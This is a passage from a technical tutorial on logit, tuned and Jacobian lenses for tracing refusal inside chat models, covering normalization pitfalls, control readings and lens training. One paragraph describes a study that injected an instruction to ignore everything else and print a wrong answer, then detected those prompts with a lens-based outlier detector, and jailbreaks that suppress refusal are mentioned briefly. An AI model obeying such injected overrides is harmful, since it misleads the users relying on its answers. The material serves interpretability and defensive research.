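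The offset adds a fixed amount, $w_y \cdot \beta$, to each token's logit, whatever the prompt. If it raises the second token's logit by 0.5 relative to the first's, the first token still leads by 2.20 without the outlier, but the second leads by 0.41 with it. Under LayerNorm, an outlier can therefore reverse a margin even if that coordinate has zero weight in both tokens' rows, whereas under RMSNorm such an outlier could only shrink the margin. Feeding the lens a state of all zeros shows which tokens the offset alone ranks highest. If the same tokens lead in the early layers on real prompts, they probably come from the offset.

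Some newer models add normalization inside each layer. Gemma 2 normalizes both the input and the output of every attention and MLP part, while OLMo 2 normalizes only the output. For the attention part, leaving out positions, the updates are

$$\text{Gemma 2:}\;\; h' = h + \mathrm{Norm}\big(\mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(h))\big), \qquad \text{OLMo 2:}\;\; h' = h + \mathrm{Norm}\big(\mathrm{Attn}(h)\big).$$

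Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 don't normalize the residual stream itself, so the lens formula still applies, unlike in the original transformer. But a reading of a single component can easily go wrong. A hook on the attention module copies its output before the extra normalization, whereas the model adds the normalized output to the stream. The module names are also inconsistent. In Hugging Face's version of Llama, "post_attention_layernorm" normalizes the input to the MLP, but in its versions of Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, it normalizes the attention output.

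Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 also apply a softcap, a function that compresses large logits. It preserves the ranking of tokens but shrinks the margins between their logits. Under Gemma 2's cap of 30, logits of 40 and 20 become 26.1 and 17.5, so the margin falls from 20 to 8.6. A lens that omits the softcap will fail the last-layer check.

### Why the early layers are hard to read

On some models, the early readings are unusable even with correct normalization. GPT-Neo-2.7B was unreadable before layer 21 of its 32 layers. Belrose and colleagues also had trouble with BLOOM and with OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In both, the top word was often the input token itself in more than half of the layers.

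One plausible reason for this echo is that the residual stream starts as the input token's embedding, and both models use the same matrix to embed and unembed. A state that has changed little from that embedding scores highest on its own token. At the last prompt position, the input token is the end of the chat template, so the echo would be the same on every prompt. It gives no information about refusal, and a researcher who tracks only two chosen words would not notice it.

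Coordinates that change their meaning from layer to layer are a more general problem. To measure the change, Belrose and colleagues computed a covariance matrix for each layer of Pythia-12B, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. They compared two layers' matrices $A$ and $B$ using

$$\frac{\langle A, B\rangle_F}{\lVert A\rVert_F\,\lVert B\rVert_F},$$

the cosine similarity of the matrices treated as long vectors. With the two outliers removed, the similarity declined smoothly as the layers moved further apart. The last layer often differed sharply even from the layers just before it, which is unfortunate for a method that reads every layer as if it were the last.

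It is less clear what kind of change matters most. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) attributes the mismatch mainly to differences in the scale and offset of single coordinates, and checks its lens readings with a correction that adjusts only those. This correction would miss a rotation of the coordinates. The tuned lens, a full trained correction, handles rotation as well as scale and offset.

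Layers also partly cancel each other's output. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what each layer added to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers tended to add opposing vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both vectors are equally long, the second cancels a fifth of the first. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show it, so experience with the lens on GPT-2 may not apply to current models.

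This matters for refusal traces because they are read at the end of the chat template. In Llama-3.1-8B, that part of the template contains newlines and the word "assistant", which were among the tokens with the most reversals. A newline averaged 12.4 reversals across the model's 32 layers, compared with 7.6 for "sustainability". If refusal words lead at layer 9 but not at layer 10, layer 10 may have reversed what layer 9 added.

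Even where the words make sense, they can depend on the random weights the model had before training. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares five versions of Pythia-410M that differ only in those starting weights. The same pair of contrasting prompts produced different words in different versions. Tracking words that the model actually uses to open its refusals is therefore safer than basing an argument on whichever words appear at a middle layer.

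### Common words and other fixed preferences

At a given layer, a lens can favour some tokens regardless of the prompt. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging each token's probability over many positions, once for the lens at layer $\ell$ and once for the model's real output. They then computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two averages, which would be zero for an unbiased lens. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens scored 4 to 5 bits at most layers. At 4 bits, the lens gives a typical output token about a sixteenth of the probability it should have. The final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they tested differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. With so much bias, a rise in the probability of "Sorry" from one layer to the next may reflect a difference between the layers rather than the model's response to the request.

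Part of the bias concerns how common a word is. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) grouped tokens by their frequency in English Wikipedia and recorded which group the top token came from at each layer. They tested GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. With a tuned lens, one of the ten most frequent tokens ranked first in over 75% of cases at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, compared with about a third in the final output. With the plain logit lens, however, most of the top tokens in early layers came from outside the thousand most frequent. Gupta and colleagues think the likely reason is that most of the vocabulary is in that group, so it would supply most of the top tokens if they were picked almost at random.

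They also tested whether training had caused the tuned lens's preference for common words. When they cut the influence of "the" on the training by a factor of 1,000, it was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers. This supports their view that early states contain little more than general word statistics. But the readings would be much the same if the tuned lens predicted common words whenever it could extract little from a state.

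A word's frequency can be mistaken for a sign of refusal. "I" is one of the most common words in English and also the first word of "I cannot". A tuned lens may rank it high at an early layer because it is common, and the logit lens may rank it too low for reasons equally unrelated to the request. In Pythia-6.9B, about 80% of the very common words that ranked first at the first layer no longer did by the last layer.

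The text used to train a lens can also affect its output. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, fitted Jacobian lenses, which also learn a correction from sample text, to the model Ministral-3-8B. At layer 22, lenses fitted on English text gave different top tokens from lenses fitted on Chinese text for all 80 test prompts, even though the states were identical. Two lenses fitted on different samples of the same language gave different top tokens for at most 10% of prompts. The plain logit lens isn't trained on text, so it avoids this problem.

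The logit lens does depend on an unembedding matrix that the model learned from its own training data. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) split the change in a token's last-layer logit between two training checkpoints into

$$\Delta z_y = \Delta h \cdot w_y + h \cdot \Delta w_y + \Delta h \cdot \Delta w_y ,$$

where $h$ is the normalized state. The first term comes from the state, the second from the unembedding row and the third from both. Early in the training of Pythia-6.9B, a linear probe could tell almost perfectly from the last state whether a sentence needed a singular or a plural verb, while the model's own choice between the two verb forms was still at chance. The gap mostly closed later in training, so it should matter less for a finished model.

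The equation still applies when comparing a base model with its chat version, because fine-tuning may have changed the unembedding matrix as well as the states. Reading both models' states with one matrix and then the other shows how much of the difference comes from the matrix, though the result can be misleading. Reading early states of Pythia-1B with the finished model's matrix raised accuracy on the verb task from 80.0% to 92.5%, but accuracy fell to 56.6% after He and colleagues rotated that matrix to match the early one. Much of the improvement had depended on which coordinates the two matrices used.

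The length of a token's unembedding row also affects its logit. Doubling the row doubles the logit, positive or negative, for every state. For one analysis, He and colleagues used only pairs of answers whose row lengths differed by a factor of 1.65 or less, and the same rule would suit a pair of refusal and compliance words. *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) goes further and removes up to eight of the strongest directions shared by the rows before reading off words. If a refusal margin disappears after this removal, it probably reflected something that large groups of tokens share, such as frequency.

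### Control readings

**Harmless control prompts** show a layer's default bias. If the refusal margin at layer 8 averages 1.2 logits on harmful requests and 1.1 on harmless ones, only 0.1 logits depend on the kind of request. The harmless set should include prompts that share words with the harmful ones, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", because otherwise the difference may only reflect violent vocabulary.

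**Random token pairs** test whether the chosen words matter. Harmful and harmless requests differ in topic and style, so their states differ in many directions, and almost any two tokens will separate them to some extent. For a pair $(a, b)$, the separation at layer $\ell$ is

$$D_\ell(a,b) = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmful}}(z_{\ell,a} - z_{\ell,b}) - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmless}}(z_{\ell,a} - z_{\ell,b}).$$

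If the refusal pair's value is no larger than a typical random pair's, the layer separates the requests but not in terms of refusal words. Swapping $a$ and $b$ only reverses the sign, so the comparison should use absolute values.

The pairs can be chosen as in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), which draws 256 pairs from tokens that consist of a space followed by 3 to 14 English letters and whose text the tokenizer encodes back to the same single token. The first token of a reply usually has no space before it, so a refusal trace needs the same rule without the space. It also helps to choose random tokens with about the same frequency and row length as the refusal words.

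**A positive control** is necessary before an empty reading can count as evidence. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) used word lists to search the lens's top 100 tokens for traces of trained-in behaviours. For one behaviour, a main trace contained no words about recipes or poison, but another reading contained ten matching words at layer 32, so the lens could detect such content. For refusal, a simple equivalent is to instruct the model to answer with the single word "Sorry". If the lens still shows nothing below layer 15, an empty reading at those layers on harmful requests means little.

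**Shuffled lists** are a useful check when a person or another model interprets the top words. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a judge model received the top tokens from DeepSeek V3's internal states and had to identify the answer DeepSeek was working out. Its first guess was right in 74.6% of cases, but in only 0.6% when the researchers gave it the list from a different example, so it wasn't simply guessing from the task.

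Comparing only two words can be misleading when both are improbable. If "Sorry" has a probability of 0.0002 and "Sure" has 0.0001, "Sorry" gets 67% of the total for the two words. Checking their probabilities over the full vocabulary reveals the problem. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), which deals with fake-news detection, reports results both for the full vocabulary and for the two allowed answers. In the middle layers, the top token was often an ordinary word rather than one of the answers, so the useful signal was in the upper layers.

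| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The last layer disagrees with the model's output | Normalization applied twice or not at all, or a missing softcap | Compare with the model's own logits, using raw states copied by a hook |
| Refusal words lead clearly in the first layers | The division has enlarged a very short state | Plot the root mean square, and recompute with the last layer's divisor |
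| Probabilities are almost flat at one layer or position | A few very large coordinates | Compute their share of the squared total, and replace them in a copy |
| Refusal and compliance words swap places when all gains are 1 | Gains learned for the last layer | Report both versions, and don't rely on the order at that layer |
| The same words lead on every prompt | LayerNorm's offset, an echo of the template's last token, or word frequency | Read an all-zero state, look up the input token, and run harmless control prompts |
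| Refusal words rise equally on harmless prompts | A fixed preference of that layer | Subtract the harmless average, and include harmless prompts with alarming words |
| Refusal words separate harmful from harmless requests, but so do other words | General differences in topic or style | Compare with 256 random token pairs of similar frequency and row length |
| Unrelated or rare words lead | The layer uses different coordinates | Run the forced "Sorry" control, and treat the layer as unreadable if it fails |
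| A lead appears at one layer and vanishes at the next | Neighbouring layers that partly cancel each other | Look at several layers on either side |
| "Sorry" beats "Sure", but neither ranks high | A comparison limited to two words | Report full-vocabulary probabilities and ranks |
| A base model and its chat version give different traces | Changed states, a changed unembedding matrix, or both | Read both models with the same matrix |
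| A reader sees refusal in the lists of top words | The reader's expectations | Shuffle the lists between prompts |

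## Training a tuned lens for a chat model

Many of the logit lens's faults arise because it treats every layer's state as if it came from the last layer. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a separate correction for each layer and applies it before unembedding. This makes many early layers readable, but the readings depend on the training text as well as the model. In refusal research, a badly chosen training set can produce a refusal signal that isn't in the layer.

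### The formula and the training target

At layer $\ell$, the tuned lens gives token $y$ the probability

$$\hat p_\ell(y) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)_y .$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ converts the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer, and the offset $b_\ell$ accounts for what the later layers add on average. Belrose and colleagues call the pair a translator. The tuned lens uses the model's own normalization and unembedding matrix, which training leaves unchanged. Each $A_\ell$ starts as the identity matrix and each $b_\ell$ as zero, so an untrained tuned lens is exactly the logit lens.

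Training adjusts each translator to minimize the average divergence from the model's final output $p_L$ over many token positions:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_L \,\|\, \hat p_\ell)\big].$$

In the three-token example from the section on the logit lens, the reading after layer 1 was 0.19 for "Sorry", 0.14 for "Sure" and 0.67 for "The", while the final output was 0.68, 0.05 and 0.28. The divergence is 0.57 (using natural logarithms). Its gradient for each logit is the lens's probability minus the model's, or −0.49 for "Sorry", 0.10 for "Sure" and 0.39 for "The". A training step moves against the gradient, so it changes the translator to raise "Sorry" and lower the other two.

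The lens is trained to match the model's whole output distribution rather than the word that actually comes next in the text. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training would not reward the lens for learning facts about the text that the model had missed. This target also requires no labels for whether prompts were refused or answered.

### Steps, data and cost

The original recipe has four steps:

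1. **Prepare the text.** Join documents, cut them into chunks of 2,048 tokens and set some aside for evaluation.
2. **Run the frozen model.** At every position, keep the state after each layer and the final output distribution.
3. **Compute the loss.** Apply each layer's translator, normalize, unembed and measure the divergence from the output.
4. **Update the translators.** Belrose and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with Nesterov momentum for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each. The learning rate started at 1.0 and fell linearly. They clipped gradients to a norm of 1 and set the weight decay to 0.001.

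This adds up to about 65.5 million tokens. Where possible, the researchers took the text from the validation set of the model's own pretraining data. GPT-2 and BLOOM had no public validation set, so the researchers used the Pile, a large collection of English text, for those models.

*What do your logits know?* (2026) still uses the recipe, applying it to newer models with the original settings and checking the lenses on 16.4 million tokens from a separate part of the Pile. The recipe's details may matter little on general text. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes lenses trained with a different optimizer on 100 million tokens of web text. For Pythia, the new lens's layer profiles correlated at 0.94 to 0.99 with those from the published lens.

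For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, a full lens has

$$32 \times (4{,}096^2 + 4{,}096) \approx 537 \text{ million}$$

parameters. That is about 7% of the model's own size, or 2.1 GB in 32-bit numbers. Learning a new unembedding matrix for each layer would be far more expensive, because the model's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens would require 525 million parameters per layer. Belrose and colleagues tried this alternative on their models and found that it needed more steps and larger batches, and often ended up with worse predictions.

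Belrose and colleagues' code trained a full set of translators in under an hour on a machine with eight Nvidia A40 processors. For a model like Llama-3.1-8B, most of the computation would come from unembedding each position 32 times. By a rough count, that takes twice as many multiplications as running the model, not counting the gradients. The logits for one chunk at one layer take up about 1 GB in 32-bit numbers, so it makes sense to process the layers one at a time. The group released trained lenses for the most common models of 2023, but anyone studying a newer chat model will probably have to train one.

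### What the original experiments found

Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters. Their main measure was perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 10 equally likely words. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth for all sizes of Pythia and for GPT-NeoX-20B, and its results varied less between separately trained models. It also produced sensible words at layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B where the logit lens did not, and was much less biased toward particular tokens.

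A translator trained on one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers too, with a modest loss. The loss grew as the layers' covariance matrices became less alike (a rank correlation of −0.78). Each layer has its own translator, so a jump in the refusal margin between layers 14 and 15 could come from the change of translator. If using the layer 14 translator for both layers removes the jump, the states probably did not change much.

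The most relevant result for chat models concerns Vicuna 13B, a version of LLaMA 13B fine-tuned on conversations. Belrose and colleagues combined the translators from a LLaMA lens with Vicuna's unembedding matrix, then compared the result with a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On general text, the borrowed lens was worse by at most 0.3 bits per byte. On conversations about helpful and harmless behaviour, they found no significant difference. But an average over whole conversations is weak evidence of how well the lens works at the single position where a reply begins, and Vicuna is an early chat model. A borrowed lens for a current model therefore needs its own test at that position.

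Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the lens relies on the same directions in the residual stream as the model. They searched for the direction whose removal changed the lens's output most, then for the next most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. To remove a direction, they replaced each state's component along it with the average value. They then removed the same directions from the model and measured the change in its output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that influenced the lens's output also influenced the model's.

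A second test measured whether the two outputs also changed in the same way. In Pythia 160M, the researchers replaced the values along the ten most influential directions with values from a different text, one token at a time. The resulting changes in the lens and model outputs agreed more at later layers, and somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. Both experiments used small base models and general text, so a lens trained on refusals might still rely on something the model doesn't use.

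One of the first applications of the tuned lens was related to compliance. The researchers gave Pythia 12B prompts with an added instruction to ignore everything else and print a wrong answer. They recorded the log probabilities of the possible answers at every layer and gave these to an outlier detector trained only on normal prompts. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the detector separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly with the tuned lens, scoring 1.00, but scored 0.61 with the logit lens, where chance is 0.50. A simpler detector that used the activations of one middle layer also scored 1.00, so the task did not require a lens.

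### What a translator can and cannot repair

The software library's documentation, FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens*, explains that a model may rotate, shift or stretch its representations from layer to layer. The small examples from earlier sections show how a translator handles each of these:

- **Shift.** If layer 3 adds (2, 0) on every prompt, an offset of (2, 0) corrects the layer 1 reading for "Sorry" from 0.19 to 0.49.
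- **Rotation.** If layer 1 stores its two coordinates in swapped order, a matrix that swaps them back corrects the reading from 0.75 to 0.19.
- **Stretch.** In the four-coordinate example with an outlier of 50, a matrix that sets the outlier to zero restores the original difference of 2.67 between the first two logits. This works because the translator, unlike the gains, acts before the division by the root mean square.

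The translator can also reduce the problem of very short states by making a state's length matter, as it does in the model. With an offset of (0, 1), the states (3, 1) and (0.03, 0.01) no longer give the same reading for "Sorry". The long state gives 0.56 and the short one gives 0.17, close to the 0.16 that the offset gives by itself.

However, a translator applies the same affine map to every prompt, so it can reproduce a later layer that treats two kinds of request differently only to the extent that one affine map suits both. It also works on one position at a time. Suppose the evidence that a request is harmful sits at the word "burglary" until attention copies it to the last prompt position at layer 12. No translator can recover that evidence from the last position at layer 11, however much training data it has. A low refusal reading at the last position is therefore correct, even though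 the evidence is already present at "burglary".

Training a translator can also hide a bug. If the code normalizes a state twice, training will adjust the matrix and the offset to compensate, and the lens may appear to work. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports that on a geography task, a lens-based score at the last layer of a Qwen model was 0.002 with the logit lens and 0.576 with a tuned lens. A gap like this is a reason to run the last-layer check before training any translators.

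### Skipping ahead to the answer

A more basic problem is that the lens is trained to predict the model's final output. It can reach a low loss by using whatever information in the layer predicts that output, even if the model has not yet done the computation that produces it.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output instead of showing the steps in between. In one example, the model had to work out "Mars" before it could answer "red". On a scale where 100 is the last layer, the tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onward. The logit lens gave fragments of words up to layer 58, then showed "Mars" and "red". "Mars" also appeared in some of the tuned lens's readings, but at lower ranks.

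They then tested the lenses on six sets of prompts for which they knew an intermediate concept in advance. The tuned lens recovered fewer of these concepts than either the logit lens or the Jacobian lens, another corrected readout. It recovered almost none on two sets where the next token was a period or a line break, since a lens that predicts the next token would be expected to show that token instead of the concept.

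For refusal, the likely shortcut is harmful vocabulary. In a training set where most requests about weapons are answered with "I cannot", a translator can learn to turn signs of a dangerous topic into a high score for "I". The lens would then show a refusal at an early layer, where the model may have represented only the topic. Jailbreaks that suppress refusal but not the model's signal for harmfulness would expose the error. On these prompts, the lens could show refusal in the early layers and compliance in the later ones, and a reader would think that the model had switched from one to the other. Harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process could produce the same false reversal.

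How much this matters depends on the purpose of the trace. Someone who wants to forecast whether a reply will begin with a refusal doesn't need the intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues themselves found that the tuned lens predicted the model's next token better than the other lenses at every depth. At the last prompt position, the next token is the first word of the reply, which is usually the focus of a refusal trace. But an accurate forecast at layer 10 shows only that the outcome is predictable from that layer, not that refusal words already rank highest there or that the outcome is fixed.

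The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, but its readings at earlier layers can still differ from that output. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM-560M and two GPT-Neo models prompts containing incorrect worked examples. Readings from an early layer were more accurate than the final output, which had fallen to chance.

Gupta and colleagues compared the lens with an intervention. On multiple-choice questions, they used the lens to find the layer at which the permitted letters fill the top ranks. They then replaced the model's state during such a question with its state from a sentiment task, where the answers are "positive" and "negative". The model still answered with a letter when they did this in the early layers, but it answered with a sentiment word when they did it after the layer the lens had identified. The lens had therefore found a real transition, but in the kind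 of answer rather than the choice between answers. In both studies, the early layers may not have contained enough information to predict the outcome. Refusal could be easier to predict from early layers, because harmful requests often contain obvious words.

A lens that predicts the model's output well can still be a poor guide to which layer to steer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* compares the two lenses for choosing where to steer Gemma-2-2B, that is, where to add a vector to the residual stream to change the output. Choosing with the logit lens gave the best layer, or one nearly as good, for four of five task families, compared with one of five for the tuned lens. On analogies, steering worked best at layer 24, but choosing with the tuned lens gave layer 21, where steering had only 8% of the effect it had at layer 24.

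Results on images point the same way. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) trained tuned lenses on the vectors that represent parts of an image inside a language model, then used a judge model to check whether the top words described that part of the image. Compared with the logit lens, the share of interpretable vectors rose from 7.1% to 8.9% in one pairing of language model and image encoder and fell in the other three, with the largest drop from 34.3% to 25.2%. Training a lens to predict the next word doesn't necessarily make its output describe the image. The training set was also small, at about 1.15 million image tokens, so a lack of data may explain part of the failure.

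### How an offset learns the refusal rate

Suppose that a layer contains no information about whether the model will refuse. The lens can still lower its loss by choosing a good constant prediction. For a constant distribution $q$, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_L\,\|\,q)\big] = \text{constant} - \sum_y \bar p(y)\log q(y),$$

where $\bar p$ is the model's average output over the training set. The loss is lowest when $q = \bar p$. The best constant prediction for a refusal word is therefore its average probability in the training data.

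If a model gives "I" a probability of 0.9 on prompts it refuses and 0.02 on prompts it answers, the average probability of "I" across the training set is 0.11 when the model refuses 10% of the prompts, 0.46 when it refuses 50% and 0.72 when it refuses 80%. A researcher who trains a lens mostly on refused prompts could therefore see "I" ranked first from the first layer, on every prompt.

Epifantsev and colleagues sampled replies to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama-3.1-8B refused in 3,713 of 36,680 replies. "I" opened 99.5% of its refusals and 1.7% of its other replies, or about 12% of all its replies. Qwen3-8B refused far less often, and "I" or "As" opened about 2% of its replies. If a lens for the last prompt position had no information about the request and matched these rates, it would show a refusal probability six times as high for Llama as for Qwen.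 The difference would come from how often the two models refuse, not from anything in the early layers.

In a tuned lens, the offset can store this average because it is the same for every prompt. Suppose training on mostly refused prompts has given the three-token model's lens an offset of (1, 0) and left the matrix at the identity. In the logit lens, the short state (−0.03, 0.01) favours "Sure" over "Sorry" by 2.68 logits. The tuned lens adds the offset to get (0.97, 0.01), which favours "Sorry" by 2.83. A state a hundred times as long, (−3, 1), would still favour "Sure" even with the offset added. The offset outweighs the state most easily when the state is short, as it often is in early layers.

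Gurnee and colleagues observed something similar in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, where the matrix was practically the identity. When they removed the offset, the tuned lens gave almost the same readings as the logit lens. The whole improvement in prediction had come from this constant offset, and they describe the lens at these layers as "ignoring the input".

It is easy to measure how much the offset contributes. For a refusal token $a$ and a compliance token $b$, let $u = g \odot (w_a - w_b)$ be the difference between their unembedding rows after applying the gains. The margin in the tuned lens is then

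$$\hat m_\ell = \frac{u \cdot A_\ell h_\ell}{\hat r_\ell} + \frac{u \cdot b_\ell}{\hat r_\ell}, \qquad \hat r_\ell = \mathrm{RMS}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

In the example, the first term is −0.09 and the second is 2.92. Only the first contains evidence from the prompt, apart from the effect of the state on the shared divisor. Plotting the two terms separately shows whether an early refusal lead comes from the state. (For models with LayerNorm, the formula also needs the extra terms given earlier.)

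The difference between refused and answered prompts is more reliable than the level for either group alone, because both groups share the same offset. But a large offset can shrink this difference by increasing $\hat r_\ell$, so a small difference in an early layer does not prove that the state lacks the information.

### Choosing the training data

Pretraining text is plentiful and covers many subjects, but it lacks the markers that surround a chat turn. A lens trained on it has seen no examples of the last prompt position, where the state must predict the opening of a reply. Its offset reflects the words common in ordinary text, not the refusal rate of a special set of prompts, so the lens is a useful comparison even if it fits the last position poorly.

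Training on chat data in the model's exact template removes this mismatch. The last prompt position requires no replies, because the target is the model's own output distribution there. Positions inside a reply do require reply text, and the model itself is the best source, because replies from elsewhere would put it in states that it might rarely reach in use.

Training only on the last position of each prompt makes the lens more specific but leaves very little data. Each prompt provides one training position, compared with 2,048 from a chunk of ordinary text. WMDP, the source of the questions Epifantsev and colleagues used, has 3,668 questions, so training on one prompt per question would provide 3,668 states to fit a translator with 16.8 million parameters.

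The number of training states limits what the matrix can learn. Each update to $A_\ell$ is a sum of terms $e\,h_\ell^\top$, where $e$ is an error vector and $h_\ell$ is a training state. Training that starts from the identity can therefore change how the matrix acts only along directions spanned by the training states. With 3,668 states in 4,096 dimensions, at least 428 directions stay unchanged, provided that any weight decay pulls the matrix toward the identity and not toward zero. Along those directions, the matrix still passes a new prompt's state through as the logit lens would. The spanned directions leave plenty of room for memorizing the training prompts.

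A reasonable compromise is to train the lens on all positions of a large mixture of chat and general text, then briefly on only the last prompt positions. Comparing the lens's readings before and after the second stage shows what that stage changed. If only the offset term changed, the lens probably learned the usual openings of a reply and how often each occurs.

The prompts for the second stage should include harmless requests with alarming words, and harmful requests that the model answers. Otherwise the topic alone predicts the outcome, which makes the shortcut described above more likely. Refusals should also make up a known share of the set. Training one lens with 10% refused prompts and another with 50% directly tests how the base rate affects the trace. If a feature of the trace appears with only one lens, it probably comes from the training mix.

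Training a separate lens for each prompt format can distort a comparison between formats. Epifantsev and colleagues trained one lens on open-ended questions and another on multiple-choice versions, then compared how refusal developed in the two formats. Separate lenses fit each format better, but the models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, so the second lens saw almost no refusals and training rewarded it for giving "I" a low score. A flat refusal curve in that format could therefore come partly from the lens. This isn't a concern at the last layer, where the model's own output is available and also showed almost no refusals. For earlier layers, one could apply both lenses to each format, or train a single lens on an equal mixture. A difference that remains after these changes is more likely to come from the model.

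### Testing the lens on new prompts

A lens that has memorized its training prompts will appear to predict the outcome at very early layers, so every published reading should come from prompts outside the training set. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) provides a small example of this practice. The researchers initialized their lenses to the identity, trained them on one part of BoolQ, and compared them with the logit lens on 100 prompts from outside that part. To estimate uncertainty, they resampled whole prompts 1,000 times, which avoids treating several segments of one prompt as independent evidence. The choice of lens made little difference to the paper's results, though the researchers call the test exploratory, partly because they trained with only one random seed. Epifantsev and colleagues report neither their lenses' training settings nor a held-out test of them.

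For refusal, a random split may not be strict enough, because public sets of harmful prompts often contain several versions of the same request, and these have to stay on the same side of the split. Leaving an entire subject, such as cybersecurity, out of the training data tests whether the lens has learned more than a list of topics. Jailbreaks and harmless requests with alarming words are the most informative test prompts, because the outcome differs from what the topic suggests.

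The test should compare how far the logit lens, the best constant prediction and the tuned lens each diverge from the model's output at each layer. At layer 6, for example, the logit lens might be 6.0 bits from the output, the constant 2.1 bits and the tuned lens 2.0 bits. The tuned lens then looks far better than the logit lens, but the prompt's own state accounts for only 0.1 bits of the improvement. At layer 16, the tuned lens might be 0.5 bits from the output while the constant stays at 2.1, so the reading clearly depends on the request. It is best to calculate these values separately for refused and answered prompts, because if only 5% of the test prompts end in a refusal, a lens can have a low average divergence and still be wrong about most refusals.

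## When to use a Jacobian lens or a trained probe

The logit lens and the tuned lens both score possible next tokens. Researchers studying refusal may instead need to detect whether the model represents a request as dangerous, which a Jacobian lens can help with, or to predict whether the model will refuse, whatever the wording, which a linear probe can do.

### How the Jacobian lens works

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. It estimates how a small change in a layer's state would affect the model's final states, both at the same position and at later ones. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in coordinate $i$ of a final state per unit of a tiny change in coordinate $j$ of the intermediate state. Building and using the lens takes four steps:

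1. **Run the model on sample text.** The original lens used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to pretraining data.
2. **Compute the derivatives.** For each layer $\ell$ and position $t$, find how the final state at $t$ and at every later position $t'$ responds to a change in $h_{\ell,t}$.
3. **Average them.** Averaging over positions and prompts leaves one square matrix per layer.
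4. **Read a new state.** Multiply it by the layer's matrix, then apply the model's own normalization and unembedding matrix.

In symbols,

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad p^{J}_\ell(y) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)_y .$$

Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. At the last layer, each state affects only itself, one for one, so the average is a multiple of the identity. RMSNorm removes the multiple, so the lens matches the logit lens there and the last-layer check from earlier sections still works. The default lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead measures effects on the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise. It therefore becomes the logit lens one layer earlier.

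The Jacobian lens resembles a tuned lens without the offset, and the small examples from earlier sections show the difference. If layer 1 stores its two coordinates in swapped order and layer 2 swaps them back, the Jacobian is the matrix that swaps them. It corrects the reading for "Sorry" from 0.75 to 0.19, as a trained translator does. But if the later layers add (2, 0) on every prompt, that constant has a derivative of zero, so the Jacobian lens leaves the reading at 0.19, while a tuned lens raises it to 0.49. The Jacobian lens also has no offset in which to store a refusal rate.

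The Jacobian lens needs no labels or optimizer. It needs one backward pass for each coordinate of the final state, which is 4,096 passes per prompt for a model as wide as Llama-3.1-8B. Each pass gives one row of the matrix for every layer. On Sonnet 4.5, a lens built from only 10 prompts outperformed the logit lens and the tuned lens at finding intermediate concepts.

### Words the model may produce now or later

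The average includes later positions, so a high-ranking word is one that the state tends to make more likely at some point, not necessarily next. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the state's component along the lens's "Soccer" direction with an equal one along its "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an example closer to refusal, in which "WARNING" and "dangerous" appeared in the readout while the model was still processing a user's account of taking a dangerous dose of medication.

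A Jacobian lens is useful inside a request as well as at its end. At the word "burglary", a logit lens scores candidates for the next word. A Jacobian lens can rank "illegal" high there if similar states tend to make that word more likely later in the text, even before attention has moved any information to the last prompt position.

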